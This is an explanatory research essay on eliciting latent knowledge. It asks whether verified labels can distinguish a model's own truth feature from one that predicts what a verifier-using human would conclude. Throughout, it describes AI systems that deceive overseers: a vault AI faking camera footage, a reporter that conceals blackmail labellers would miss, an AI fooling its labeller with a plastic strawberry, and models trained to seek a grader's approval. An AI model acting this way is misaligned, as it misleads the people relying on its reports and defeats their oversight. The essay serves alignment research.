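# Can verified labels separate truth from what a human running the verifier would conclude?

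## Background: reading a model's knowledge, and the human simulator

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that the people questioning it cannot see for themselves. Here, a model "knows" something if its internal computation contains the information and uses it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, named the problem in December 2021. The problem is difficult because people train a model by rewarding answers they believe, and some of those answers are false.

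One possible remedy is to replace human judgment, wherever we can, with labels confirmed by computation, for example by doing a multiplication or checking a proof by machine. But a person can run the computation too. A model could therefore learn to predict what a person would conclude after running it, and that prediction would match the truth on every statement the computation settles. We don't yet know whether confirmed labels can still separate a model's knowledge from such a prediction. The question grew out of a thought experiment about a diamond.

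### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and too much machinery for a person to operate well, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would show next. A second model, trained on human ratings, scores the predicted footage, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best score.

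The search selects plans that look good on camera. Some of these stop the thief, but others put a fake diamond on the pedestal or make a camera show a false picture. Christiano and colleagues support adding more cameras, which would help, but they doubt that extra sensors would hold up against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike having owners add sensors while a powerful system searches for ways around them.

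The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict the footage correctly afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider reading out what it knows more directly by adding a reporter, a second output on the same network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can reliably answer these questions only for plans they can follow, so a weak AI runs the vault using simple plans, people watch and label what happened, and the reporter trains on their labels. They hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

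To see how this could fail, suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. The human's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, holding whatever is at that point. Two quite different reporters could come out of the training:

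- The direct translator starts from everything the predictor has inferred. It looks up which points the diamond occupies, converts them into the human's categories, and reads off the answer.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the action sequence. It then works out what a human would infer from that evidence, and gives the human's answer.

Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they respond as follows.

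| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training set, because people label only what they can understand. On those rows the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss (the error score that training reduces), and the labels don't favor either one. Once a stronger AI produces the situation in the third row, the reporters give different answers, but there are no labels to correct the wrong one. If a labeller misjudges a scene in the training set, the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct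 translator's correct answer counts as an error.

ARC then tried a series of richer labelling schemes and found a counterexample to each. In its 2022 call for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC wrote that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that a solution would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

### Activations, features and probes

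When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. They hold rich information about what the model is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the raw numbers as opaque to human readers. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this concern as one reason for inspecting activations directly.

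A feature is a pattern in the activations that tracks a property of the input, such as its language or sentiment. Many features seem to be roughly linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations is higher when the property is present. A truth feature would track the model's best estimate of whether a statement is true.

The standard tool for finding a feature is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a typical method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They feed the model a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record the activations at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they use, this gives 4,096 numbers per layer. They subtract the training-set average, multiply each number by a weight, and add up the results. A standard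 function then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0, and the resulting list of weights is the "truth direction".

A probe of this kind is a very simple reporter, and it has the same problem as the SmartVault's. Training finds weights that fit the labels, but those weights may track something other than truth. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of the network, a probe trained on plain statements about cities sorts new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. On negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), it rates the true ones as false and the false ones as true. At that depth, the probe has mostly learned a pattern that depends on whether the sentence contains a "not". Probes on the middle layers don't make this error.

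Other results are more encouraging. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, comparing them with a classifier that used only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on comparisons of size scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, a different subject, while the wording classifier scored 0.49, so wording doesn't explain the probes' performance. But the probes did not reliably track truth. When the training set contained only "larger than" statements and the test set only "smaller than" ones, the probe scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model. A score of 0.07 on true-or-false questions is far below chance, which means the probe was quite consistently tracking something other than truth.

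### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary probe needs labels, so somebody has to know the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to work without labels. CCS relies on the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

CCS starts with contrast pairs. For a question like "Are cats mammals?", it creates one version with the answer "Yes" and another with "No", and runs both through the model. The activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. CCS is after the second difference, so it removes the first by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version's activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" version's. A linear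 probe then turns what remains into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true.

Training reduces the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

- consistency: (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²
- confidence: the square of the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Alone, it would allow a useless probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5. The confidence term penalises such a probe, whose total loss is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for a probe that gives 0.9 to one version and 0.1 to the other. The confidence term would not work alone either, since a probe could minimise it by giving every statement a probability of zero.

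After training, a CCS probe sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is the true one. This is because a probe that gives 0.9 to the true version of a statement and 0.1 to the false version has the same loss as one that gives 0.1 to the true version and 0.9 to the false one. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues scored both options and kept the better one. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, at least in principle. If two statements from opposite groups are joined with "and", the result is false because one of them is false, so the group it falls into must be the false group.

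CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Putting absurd answers at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model held steady. These results are for 2022 models, and label-free methods have improved since. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 90.9% accuracy for a newer method and 63.0% for CCS.

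These scores don't show whose beliefs the probe has found. The datasets consist of questions that people can answer, such as whether a film review is positive, and on such questions the truth and human opinion mostly agree. The loss doesn't distinguish them either. For a popular misconception, a feature that tracks the facts might give the statement 0.1 and its negation 0.9, while a feature that tracks what people believe might give the statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1. Both have a loss of 0.01. The trick with "and" doesn't help, because people who reject a statement also reject any conjunction that contains it. A network trained to predict human writing would also benefit from representing what people believe, whatever else it represents. A later proof shows that even quite arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.

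Which of these features a search returns depends largely on how prominent each one is in the activations. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by removing each term of the CCS loss in turn. On a dataset of size comparisons, accuracy fell from 100% to 66% without the confidence term and did not fall at all without the consistency term. Using other means to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything did not restore the lost accuracy. They argue that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that truth is often one of these in well-made contrast pairs. When a dataset does not isolate a single feature, the result can depend on the random starting point. On one dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy averaged 71% over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised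 Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also warns that the prominent feature CCS finds may not be the knowledge researchers want.

So a search of this kind is better treated as a source of candidates, and something else has to pick the right one. The obvious method is to keep the candidate that agrees with a set of trusted labels on statements. But if those labels come from human judgment, the human simulator, a feature that tracks human judgment, will agree with them at least as well as the truth does. Labels that don't depend on what anyone believes are appealing for this reason.

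### Verifiers

A verifier is a mechanical procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. Multiplication is a simple example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't require knowing how anyone found the factors. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors takes enormously more effort than checking them, since a computer can still do the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second. Checking 83 × 97 also provides both true and false labels, because it shows that "8,051 has a factor between 1 and itself" is true and that "8,051 is prime" is false. A verified label is a label obtained in this way, and a verifiable item is a statement that some available verifier can settle.

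Proof checkers extend the idea to mathematics in general. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are far too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software, most often Lean with Mathlib, its library of nearly 300,000 theorems. The checker mechanically confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. Producing the proof is the hard part. Hales puts the work of formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 work-years, even though mathematicians already had the argument on paper.

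AI has changed how much of this anyone can produce. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from a known family of exceptions, all lie on a single line. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The checking was quick. One checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80, according to a log that Sutherland (2026) published as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

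Trusting such a verdict depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement. Lean had a soundness bug earlier in 2026. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Soundness covers only the statement as the code expresses it, so someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily this can go wrong. Its example is a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem but states something trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the code does not exclude it. Checking the statement of Alpöge's theorem was easier than usual, because the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had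 vetted its wording, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched it exactly.

Two days after the release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood the proof, which at 17 million lines is too long for any human to read. A mathematician with a checker and a large enough computer can find out in minutes whether the proof works, but without a checker could have offered little more than an educated guess.

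## What verified labels rule out and what they leave tied

A mathematician with a proof checker can reliably say whether a 17-million-line proof is correct, while one without a checker can only guess. A model that has learned a lot about people might represent both mathematicians' answers, along with its own estimate of whether the proof is correct. Suppose a search through the model's activations has found a feature for each of the three, and someone wants to use verified labels to identify which one is the model's own estimate.

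### Three features

Let S be the set of verifiable items. The candidates are:

- **T**, the truth feature, which gives the model's best estimate of whether a statement is true.
- **H**, the unaided-human feature, which gives what a person would believe without running any verifier.
- **V**, the verifier-running-human feature, which gives the verifier's verdict on items in S and equals H on everything else.

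H and V are both human simulators, but the people they simulate have different tools. The table below shows the probability of "true" that each feature assigns to each of five statements, assuming for now that the model knows the right answers and the verifier makes no mistakes.

| Statement | In S? | T | H | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,050 is prime | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,051 is prime | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
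| 8,053 is prime | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The diamond is on the pedestal (the vault stopped the thief) | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The diamond is on the pedestal (the thief took it and faked the camera picture) | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the numbers, the verifier is a program that tries dividing each number by every prime up to its square root, which for 8,053 means every prime up to 89. There is no comparable verifier for the diamond. Anyone can see that 8,050 is even, so the first row doesn't distinguish the features. The second and third rows separate H from the other two. Only the last row separates T from V, and no verifier can label it.

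T and V agree on all of S if the verifier is sound and also complete on S, meaning that it accepts every true statement there. Completeness is a real restriction for proof checkers, because no checker can settle every mathematical statement, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. The verifiable items are therefore the statements that somebody has proved or disproved. A labeller who marks statements "false" because nobody has proved them will get some of them wrong.

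### Twenty labels

We can compare the candidates by their likelihood, the probability each one gives to the observed labels. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between any two candidates after seeing the labels equal the odds before seeing them multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

If about half of 20 four-digit numbers are prime and none has an obvious factor, as with 8,051 and 8,053, a person glancing at them can only guess. H therefore gives each label a probability of 0.5, and its likelihood is 0.5²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. T and V give every label a probability of 1, so each has a likelihood of 1. If the three candidates started out equally probable, H now has a probability of about one in two million, and T and V have almost exactly one half each.

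The labels count so heavily against H because the items are hard for people. If people had been 99% sure of each answer and right every time, H would have kept a likelihood of 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, and the labels would hardly have counted against it. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about the SmartVault. If the people watching a scene can't tell what happened, but correct labels come from another source, training favors the direct translator over a simulator of those people. Verifiers can supply many such labels. For example, anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the product is not prime, though nobody else could tell by looking at it. This helps explain why some researchers expect a handful of labels to be enough.

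The comparison between T and V goes differently. After n labels, the odds between them are:

P(T | labels) / P(V | labels) = P(T) / P(V) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is the probability of label i under T divided by its probability under V. T and V agree on all of S, so every ratio is 1. If V was nine times as probable as T at the start, it is still nine times as probable after the labels are seen, however many there are. The odds depend entirely on whatever made one feature more probable beforehand, such as a search method biased toward simple or prominent features.

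Other features fit the labels as well as V does, because a feature that matches the verdicts on S can have any values elsewhere. One that assigns "false" to everything outside S would be easy to catch, because it would assign "false" to the statement that snow is white. V is much harder to catch, because outside S its values match what people already believe.

### When the verifier is wrong

With perfect labels, T and V are tied. Mistakes in the labels break the tie, but in favor of V.

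Suppose 3 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Requiring a perfect match would rule T out at the first wrong label, so assume a noise rate of 1%, meaning each label agrees with the right feature 99% of the time. T disagrees with the three wrong labels, so its likelihood is 0.99⁹⁹⁷ × 0.01³. V follows the verifier's output, including its mistakes. If the model can predict those mistakes, V matches all 1,000 labels and its likelihood is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. Each wrong label lowers T's likelihood relative to V's by a factor of 0.99/0.01, or 99, and the three together lower it by a factor of 99³, or about 970,000.

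That penalty is nearly as large as the one H receives from the 20 prime-number labels. The 997 correct labels don't offset it, because V matches those too. The exact factor depends on the assumed noise rate. A higher rate of 10% reduces it to 729, while 0.3%, the rate at which errors actually occurred, raises it to about 37 million.

Collecting more labels of the same quality increases the factor against T. At the same error rate, 10,000 labels would contain 30 mistakes, and the factor would be roughly 1 followed by 60 zeros. Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, warned that with human labellers, even a small advantage in fitting the labels outweighs any initial advantage the honest model had if the dataset is large enough.

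Proof checkers rarely err, so most mistakes would probably come from the steps around them. For example, the careless formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false only because of Lean's convention about zero. If someone therefore labeled the theorem's ordinary English statement "false", the label would be wrong. T would answer "true", while V would match the label by answering "false", provided the model could tell that the formal version had gone wrong.

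Christiano describes a labeller who counts the chairs in a room and overlooks one that is partly hidden. A more careful check of the video misses it too, so the wrong count goes into the training set. This does no harm if the model doesn't detect the chair either. More generally, a mistake helps a model that copies the labellers only if the model can predict the mistake from its cause. The same should hold for verifiers. If a hardware fault flips a label at random, V fails to predict it just as T does, and the odds between them don't change. But a convention about zero produces the same kind of mistake every time, so a capable model could learn it.

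There may be few limits to what a capable enough model could learn this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes an AI that has to learn what a strawberry is. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of its camera, and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. One day the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries can explain that label, so an AI trying to predict the button presses as accurately as possible would have to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

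Yudkowsky treats this as the essential difficulty for very advanced AI. Christiano and colleagues agree that the direct translator needs, in a sense, zero systematic error in the labels to score as well as the human simulator, but they worry more about which reporter training produces when the labels are perfect. If training favors the honest reporter under perfect labels, it should still do so when the labels contain few enough mistakes. They reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. They think that even one error in a billion might be achievable with enough care. They also suggest finding the few labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter's behavior and rechecking or discarding them.

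Low error rates should be easier to reach with formal verifiers than with human labellers. Several independently written checkers can check the same proof, though none of them would catch a mistake in how someone wrote the statement down. Removing every mistake would only bring T level with V.

### When the model is unsure

So far we have assumed that the model's answers are all correct and certain. In practice they will often be uncertain, which might seem to separate the two features, because a truth feature should take intermediate values for uncertain answers, whereas a verifier's verdict is always yes or no.

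But the model has to represent V before anyone has run the verifier, so V can only be a forecast of the verdict. Let t be the model's credence in a statement, meaning the probability it gives to the statement being true. Let m be the verifier's miss rate, the share of true statements that it fails to accept, and let f be its false-accept rate, the share of false statements that it accepts. There are two ways for the verifier to accept a statement. Either the statement is true and the verifier doesn't miss it, or the statement is false and the verifier wrongly lets it through. The model's forecast of acceptance is therefore:

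a = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

On an item in S, T has the value t and V has the value a. With a perfect verifier, m and f are both zero and a equals t, so T and V have the same value however unsure the model is.

Small error rates hardly change this. If the model's credence is 0.7, the miss rate is 2% and the false-accept rate is 0.1%, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.6863. The gap between the two features never exceeds the larger error rate. If the error rates are the same for every item, T and V also rank the statements in S identically by probability, so they get the same score on a test of how well a feature ranks true statements above false ones.

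Collecting many labels could reveal the small gap. If every item were like the one above, it would take about 10,000 labels, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 between a forecast of 0.7 and a forecast of 0.6863. An individual label can favor either forecast, but assuming the model's credences are accurate, the labels together would favor V, because V is a forecast of the process that produces them.

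The gap can be much larger if error rates vary from item to item and the model can predict how. For example, a labelling script might record "false" whenever the checker runs out of time. A model might assign a 95% probability to a statement being true, but also predict that its proof would be very long, with a 60% chance of running out of time. T would then be 0.95 and V would be 0.38, and over many such items the labels would clearly support V. An easy fix is for the script to leave timed-out items unlabelled, so that the remaining labels are correct again and fit T and V equally well.

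### What the labelling procedure outputs

The same argument applies beyond primes and proofs. Whatever procedure produces the labels, whether a verifier, a panel of experts or a laboratory instrument, "what the procedure outputs" fits every label, because the labels are the procedure's outputs. The truth can fit them equally well only if the procedure makes no mistakes that the model could predict.

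Arbital explains this with a causal chain. A strawberry grows on a farm, someone puts it on the pedestal, and a second person sees it, decides that it is a strawberry, and presses the button. A concept that describes a later step can predict the button at least as well as one that describes an earlier step, because the later step reflects the earlier ones and anything that goes wrong along the way. The article doesn't discuss proof checkers, but they have a similar chain. A statement is true, someone finds a proof and writes it in formal code, the checker accepts it, and a script saves a label. T describes the first step, and V describes the checker's verdict. If the script has a bug, a feature that tracks the saved file will fit the labels even better than V does.

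More experiments don't get around this, because their results come back through the same chain. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI makes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the person at the button, who presses it and gives the AI another positive label. Rerunning a verifier on a disputed item likewise gives another verdict from the same verifier.

Christiano drew the same distinction in terms of what a question-answering model might learn. In that example, a model watches several days of video and then answers questions about what happens next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" Training could produce either of two models:

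- The intended model has a picture of the world and a way of translating it into ordinary language. It answers by looking up what it expects to happen.
- The instrumental model has a similar picture of the world, which includes the process that generates the training data. It answers by predicting what that process would give as the answer.

Suppose both models correctly predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow in a way the labellers wouldn't notice. If asked, the intended model would report the blackmail and the instrumental model would conceal it. Yet the instrumental model is guaranteed to fit the training data, while the intended model fits it only where the labellers are right.

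T corresponds to the intended model. H corresponds to the instrumental model when the labellers are unaided people, and V when they can run a verifier. Christiano was writing about people with cameras and AI assistants, so applying the distinction to formal verifiers is an inference. It is fairly safe because the instrumental model predicts the output of the data-generating process, whatever that process is.

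A reader of Christiano's post objected that the difference between the two models was unclear, because people set up the whole system and so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer too. Christiano replied that the two models differ because people can be mistaken or manipulated. If someone breaks into a data center and edits the surveillance logs to hide it, "no one entered" is wrong, even though everyone who reads the logs would conclude it. The reply seems right to me for the cases that matter here, insofar as they concern plain facts. For example, 83 and 97 were factors of 8,051 before anyone multiplied them.

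Christiano also considered using better labels to rule out the instrumental model. In the "simple" labelling process, a person on the scene answers the questions. The "complex" process uses camera footage, answers from many people and records from computer programs, possibly with help from AI systems. A small dataset contains only questions that the simple process gets right. A larger one adds perhaps a tenth as many questions where the complex process revealed an error in the simple process's answer.

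There are then three candidate models: one that predicts the simple process, one that predicts the complex process, and the intended model. They correspond to H, V and T. The larger dataset rules out the first, just as the 20 prime numbers ruled out H, but the other two agree on every example in it. Christiano saw the same problem in simpler versions of the idea, where a model would just learn "whatever process you actually use to generate training data". More labels from the same process could not separate the remaining two, so Christiano turned to differences in the models' complexity.

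## The view that a few labels are enough

The tie between T and V matters only if the model contains V. Collin Burns, one of the researchers who developed CCS, argued in 2022 that a capable model would represent very few features that behave like truth. Picking out the model's own belief would then take very little information.

### Burns's case

Burns first explains why a model would represent the truth of statements that no person can judge. Suppose a prompt lists hard questions with their correct answers, and the model can answer such questions correctly although people can't. Burns expects a good text predictor to continue with more correct answers, which requires it to detect that the answers so far are correct. Computing truth would then help it predict the text, much as computing the sentiment of a review helps it predict what the reviewer writes next.

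This was a prediction about future models. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a human would say is true, and that a separate feature for the model's own belief would appear once models knew more than people. The rest of the case consists of three hypotheses:

- A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. On a random question, it may help to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so. It would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asks about Bill Gates.
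- Researchers can find all of these features. They could run a search like CCS, then search again for a feature that is just as consistent but uncorrelated with the one they already have, and so on.
- One of the features they find is the model's own belief.

If all of this holds, the remaining task is to choose from a short list. Burns measured the difficulty of that choice in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, and each further bit doubles the number of candidates it can settle. Burns imagined 1 to 3 bits remaining (2 to 8 candidates) and thought that even 10 bits (1,024 candidates) would not be very different.

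Burns hoped to supply those bits without labels, for instance by checking which candidate stays confident on questions that people can't answer. Verified labels look like a more direct way to supply them.

### How many labels it takes

A label is most useful on a statement that splits the remaining candidates evenly, because it then eliminates half of them. With well-chosen statements and no errors, 3 labels are enough for 8 candidates and 10 labels for 1,024.

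Randomly chosen statements are less efficient. If each wrong candidate has an even chance of matching each label, an average of (k − 1)/2ⁿ wrong candidates from a list of k remain after n labels. The last column below gives the number of labels needed to bring this average under 0.01.

| Candidates | Bits | Labels, well-chosen statements | Labels, random statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
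| 8 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 17 |

Image classifiers already work this way. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds would both score perfectly on it. The paper's method trains several classifiers to fit the labels while making their answers on unlabelled images as independent of each other as possible. It then collects labels for the images on which the classifiers disagree most, such as one of a cow in a desert. On datasets where a misleading cue always accompanied the right answer in training, the method did better with 4 such labels than two standard fine-tuning methods did with 128.

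Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to find the best of N classifiers:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

Here δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong classifier, and Δ is the gap in error rate between the best classifier and the runner-up. With δ at 1% and Δ at 0.5, the formula gives about 59 labels for 8 candidates and 98 for 1,024. These numbers are higher than those in the table because the formula also covers cases where the best classifier makes mistakes. A longer list requires few extra labels, which supports Burns's relaxed attitude to 10 bits. A smaller gap requires many more, about 5,900 for 8 candidates with Δ at 0.05.

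T and V agree on S, so the gap between them there is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. Lee and colleagues drew their labels from the kind of images they wanted the classifier to work on, whereas verified labels come only from S. The counterpart of the cow in the desert would be a statement outside S that people get wrong.

Still, the search for candidates doesn't need labels. If the model contains both T and V, a search that rewards disagreement on unlabelled statements could in principle find both, along with statements on which they differ. Researchers would then know they had two candidates, rather than mistaking V for the only one.

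But such a search can miss features that predict the labels. Lee and colleagues tested theirs on collages of four small pictures, any of which could predict the label during training. With four classifiers, the best score was 99.4% for handwritten digits, the easiest picture, and 53.4% for color photographs, the hardest. Guessing gives 50%, and the upper bound for the photographs was 68.7%. If the model's own belief is harder to extract than human opinion, a search might likewise return H and V but miss T. Verified labels would then pick V, and its perfect score on S would look like success.

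### Would a model compute V?

Burns's point about Bill Gates seems to apply to V too. A model has little reason to work out what a person with a proof checker would conclude when it is predicting the next word of a film review or a news story. Even in mathematics, the model's forecast of a reliable checker's verdict is the same as its own credence in the claim, so a separate feature for the verdict would add nothing.

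The model may still contain everything needed to compute V, and a reporter might compute it. Suppose the activations contain T, H and a feature C that is 1 for checkable statements and 0 for all others. V equals T when C is 1 and H when C is 0. The following four cases show that a linear probe can't compute V from C, T and H alone.

| Statement | C | T | H | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A provable theorem that people disbelieve | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
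| A false, uncheckable claim that people believe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A refutable claim that people believe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A true, uncheckable claim that people disbelieve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To match V, a linear probe must score the top two rows above its threshold for "true" and the bottom two below it. But C, T and H each sum to 1 over the top two rows and also over the bottom two, so both pairs have the same total score whatever the weights, and no linear probe can meet both conditions.

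So a linear probe can read V only if the model has already done some of the combining, which some models may do by default. In 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that CCS often recovered features other than knowledge, and they had to explain how a linear probe could pick up a certain combination of two properties. One of them suggested in the comments that language models tend to store an extra feature for "exactly one of these two properties holds", because later layers can then compute any yes-or-no function of the two. If a model stored such features for C with T and for C with H, a weighted sum would be enough to produce V. The commenter called the wider pattern speculation, and another reader said it would be shocking if it held generally. A nonlinear reporter could do the switching itself, so the model wouldn't need to have done any of the combining.

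The better argument that models will compute V comes from reinforcement learning, which Burns's case about text prediction didn't cover. Developers now use it extensively. An automatic grader scores the model's output, and training reinforces whatever scored well, so a model can score higher by accurately predicting the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader's preferences and measured how far their behavior followed. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the tendency to side with the grader generally rose as training went on. They also point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In the same way, T and V agree on S.

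This evidence shows how models act, but it doesn't show what a probe would find in their activations. There is also no obvious reason why a model trained only on checkable tasks would extend its predictions of the grader to statements that no grader can check.

But the grader depends on the task. When answers can be checked, it can be a program that runs the check. On other tasks, it's often a second model trained to predict human ratings. For a model trained on both kinds of task, predicting what the grader will approve means predicting the verifier's verdict where a verifier exists and human opinion everywhere else, which is very nearly the definition of V. Such training gives the model a reason to compute V that predicting ordinary text wouldn't, though this is an inference that nobody in this exchange tested.

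### How simply the model represents truth

Christiano, replying to Burns in the comments, was not very worried about rival truth-like features if the model represents truth simply enough for a linear probe to read. In that case, he argued, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any way of cheating that the ELK report describes. A cheating reporter has to work out which answers will look true, and a linear probe is too simple to do that. He therefore thought that the choice between labelled and label-free methods mattered less than how simply models represent truth.

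Honest answering would have to be simpler than the instrumental model's approach of giving whatever answer has the lowest loss. V takes that approach under verified labels.

Burns thought there was about a 75–80% chance that future models will represent truth simply enough. Most of that came from allowing people to adjust the model if necessary, for example by prompting it differently. Christiano thought the odds were better than even, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns guessed that this meant about 60% and wasn't sure how much they disagreed.

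Burns and Christiano differed more in their reasons than in their numbers. Burns expected future models to represent truth much as current models represent sentiment, which linear probes read easily. Christiano was much less clear on why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims in ordinary language so simply. He was most concerned about models that no longer learn mainly from human text, and wanted to see tests on systems such as Go programs, which never learned from true sentences. Burns shared some of this concern. MuZero, a game-playing program, has superhuman concepts that aren't connected to language, and a language model might similarly represent a fact without ever computing whether a sentence about it is true.

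Christiano also thought that adding any available labels could only help the search. But if a method performs well only with the labels, he would assume that it is overfitting, or fitting the labels without learning the intended rule. On this view, using a few labels to choose between two existing features is more reassuring than using thousands to train a reporter from scratch.

Christiano's argument works best against a reporter that would have to calculate V itself. If grader-based training has already given the model a V feature, reading V can be just as simple as reading T, because each is a single direction in the activations. The model then calculates V for other purposes, and a simple probe can read the result without repeating the calculation.

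### Hundreds of viewpoints

Soon after the CCS paper appeared, a critic argued that a model trained on enough human writing might hold hundreds of truth-like viewpoints, rather than the handful Burns expected, because language models are good at role-play. The critic imagined a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman "banal liberal" among them, disagreeing in complicated, overlapping ways. It might be hard to tell which viewpoint was the model's own using a method that was wrong 29% of the time. The critic allowed that the model's own knowledge might stand out more than the rest, but wanted an experiment to test this.

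The number of viewpoints alone isn't a serious problem. Five hundred viewpoints come to just under 9 bits, within the 10 that Burns found manageable. The error rate increases the number of labels needed, but a verifier can easily produce enough. If the right feature matches 71% of labels and the runner-up 61%, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a requirement of about 2,300 labels.

Agreement between the viewpoints is a bigger problem. An anarcho-syndicalist and a liberal may disagree about property, but both accept that 83 × 97 is 8,051. Verified labels can't separate viewpoints that defer to the verifier, as most reasonable ones would. Each such viewpoint becomes a variant of V with its own opinions outside S.

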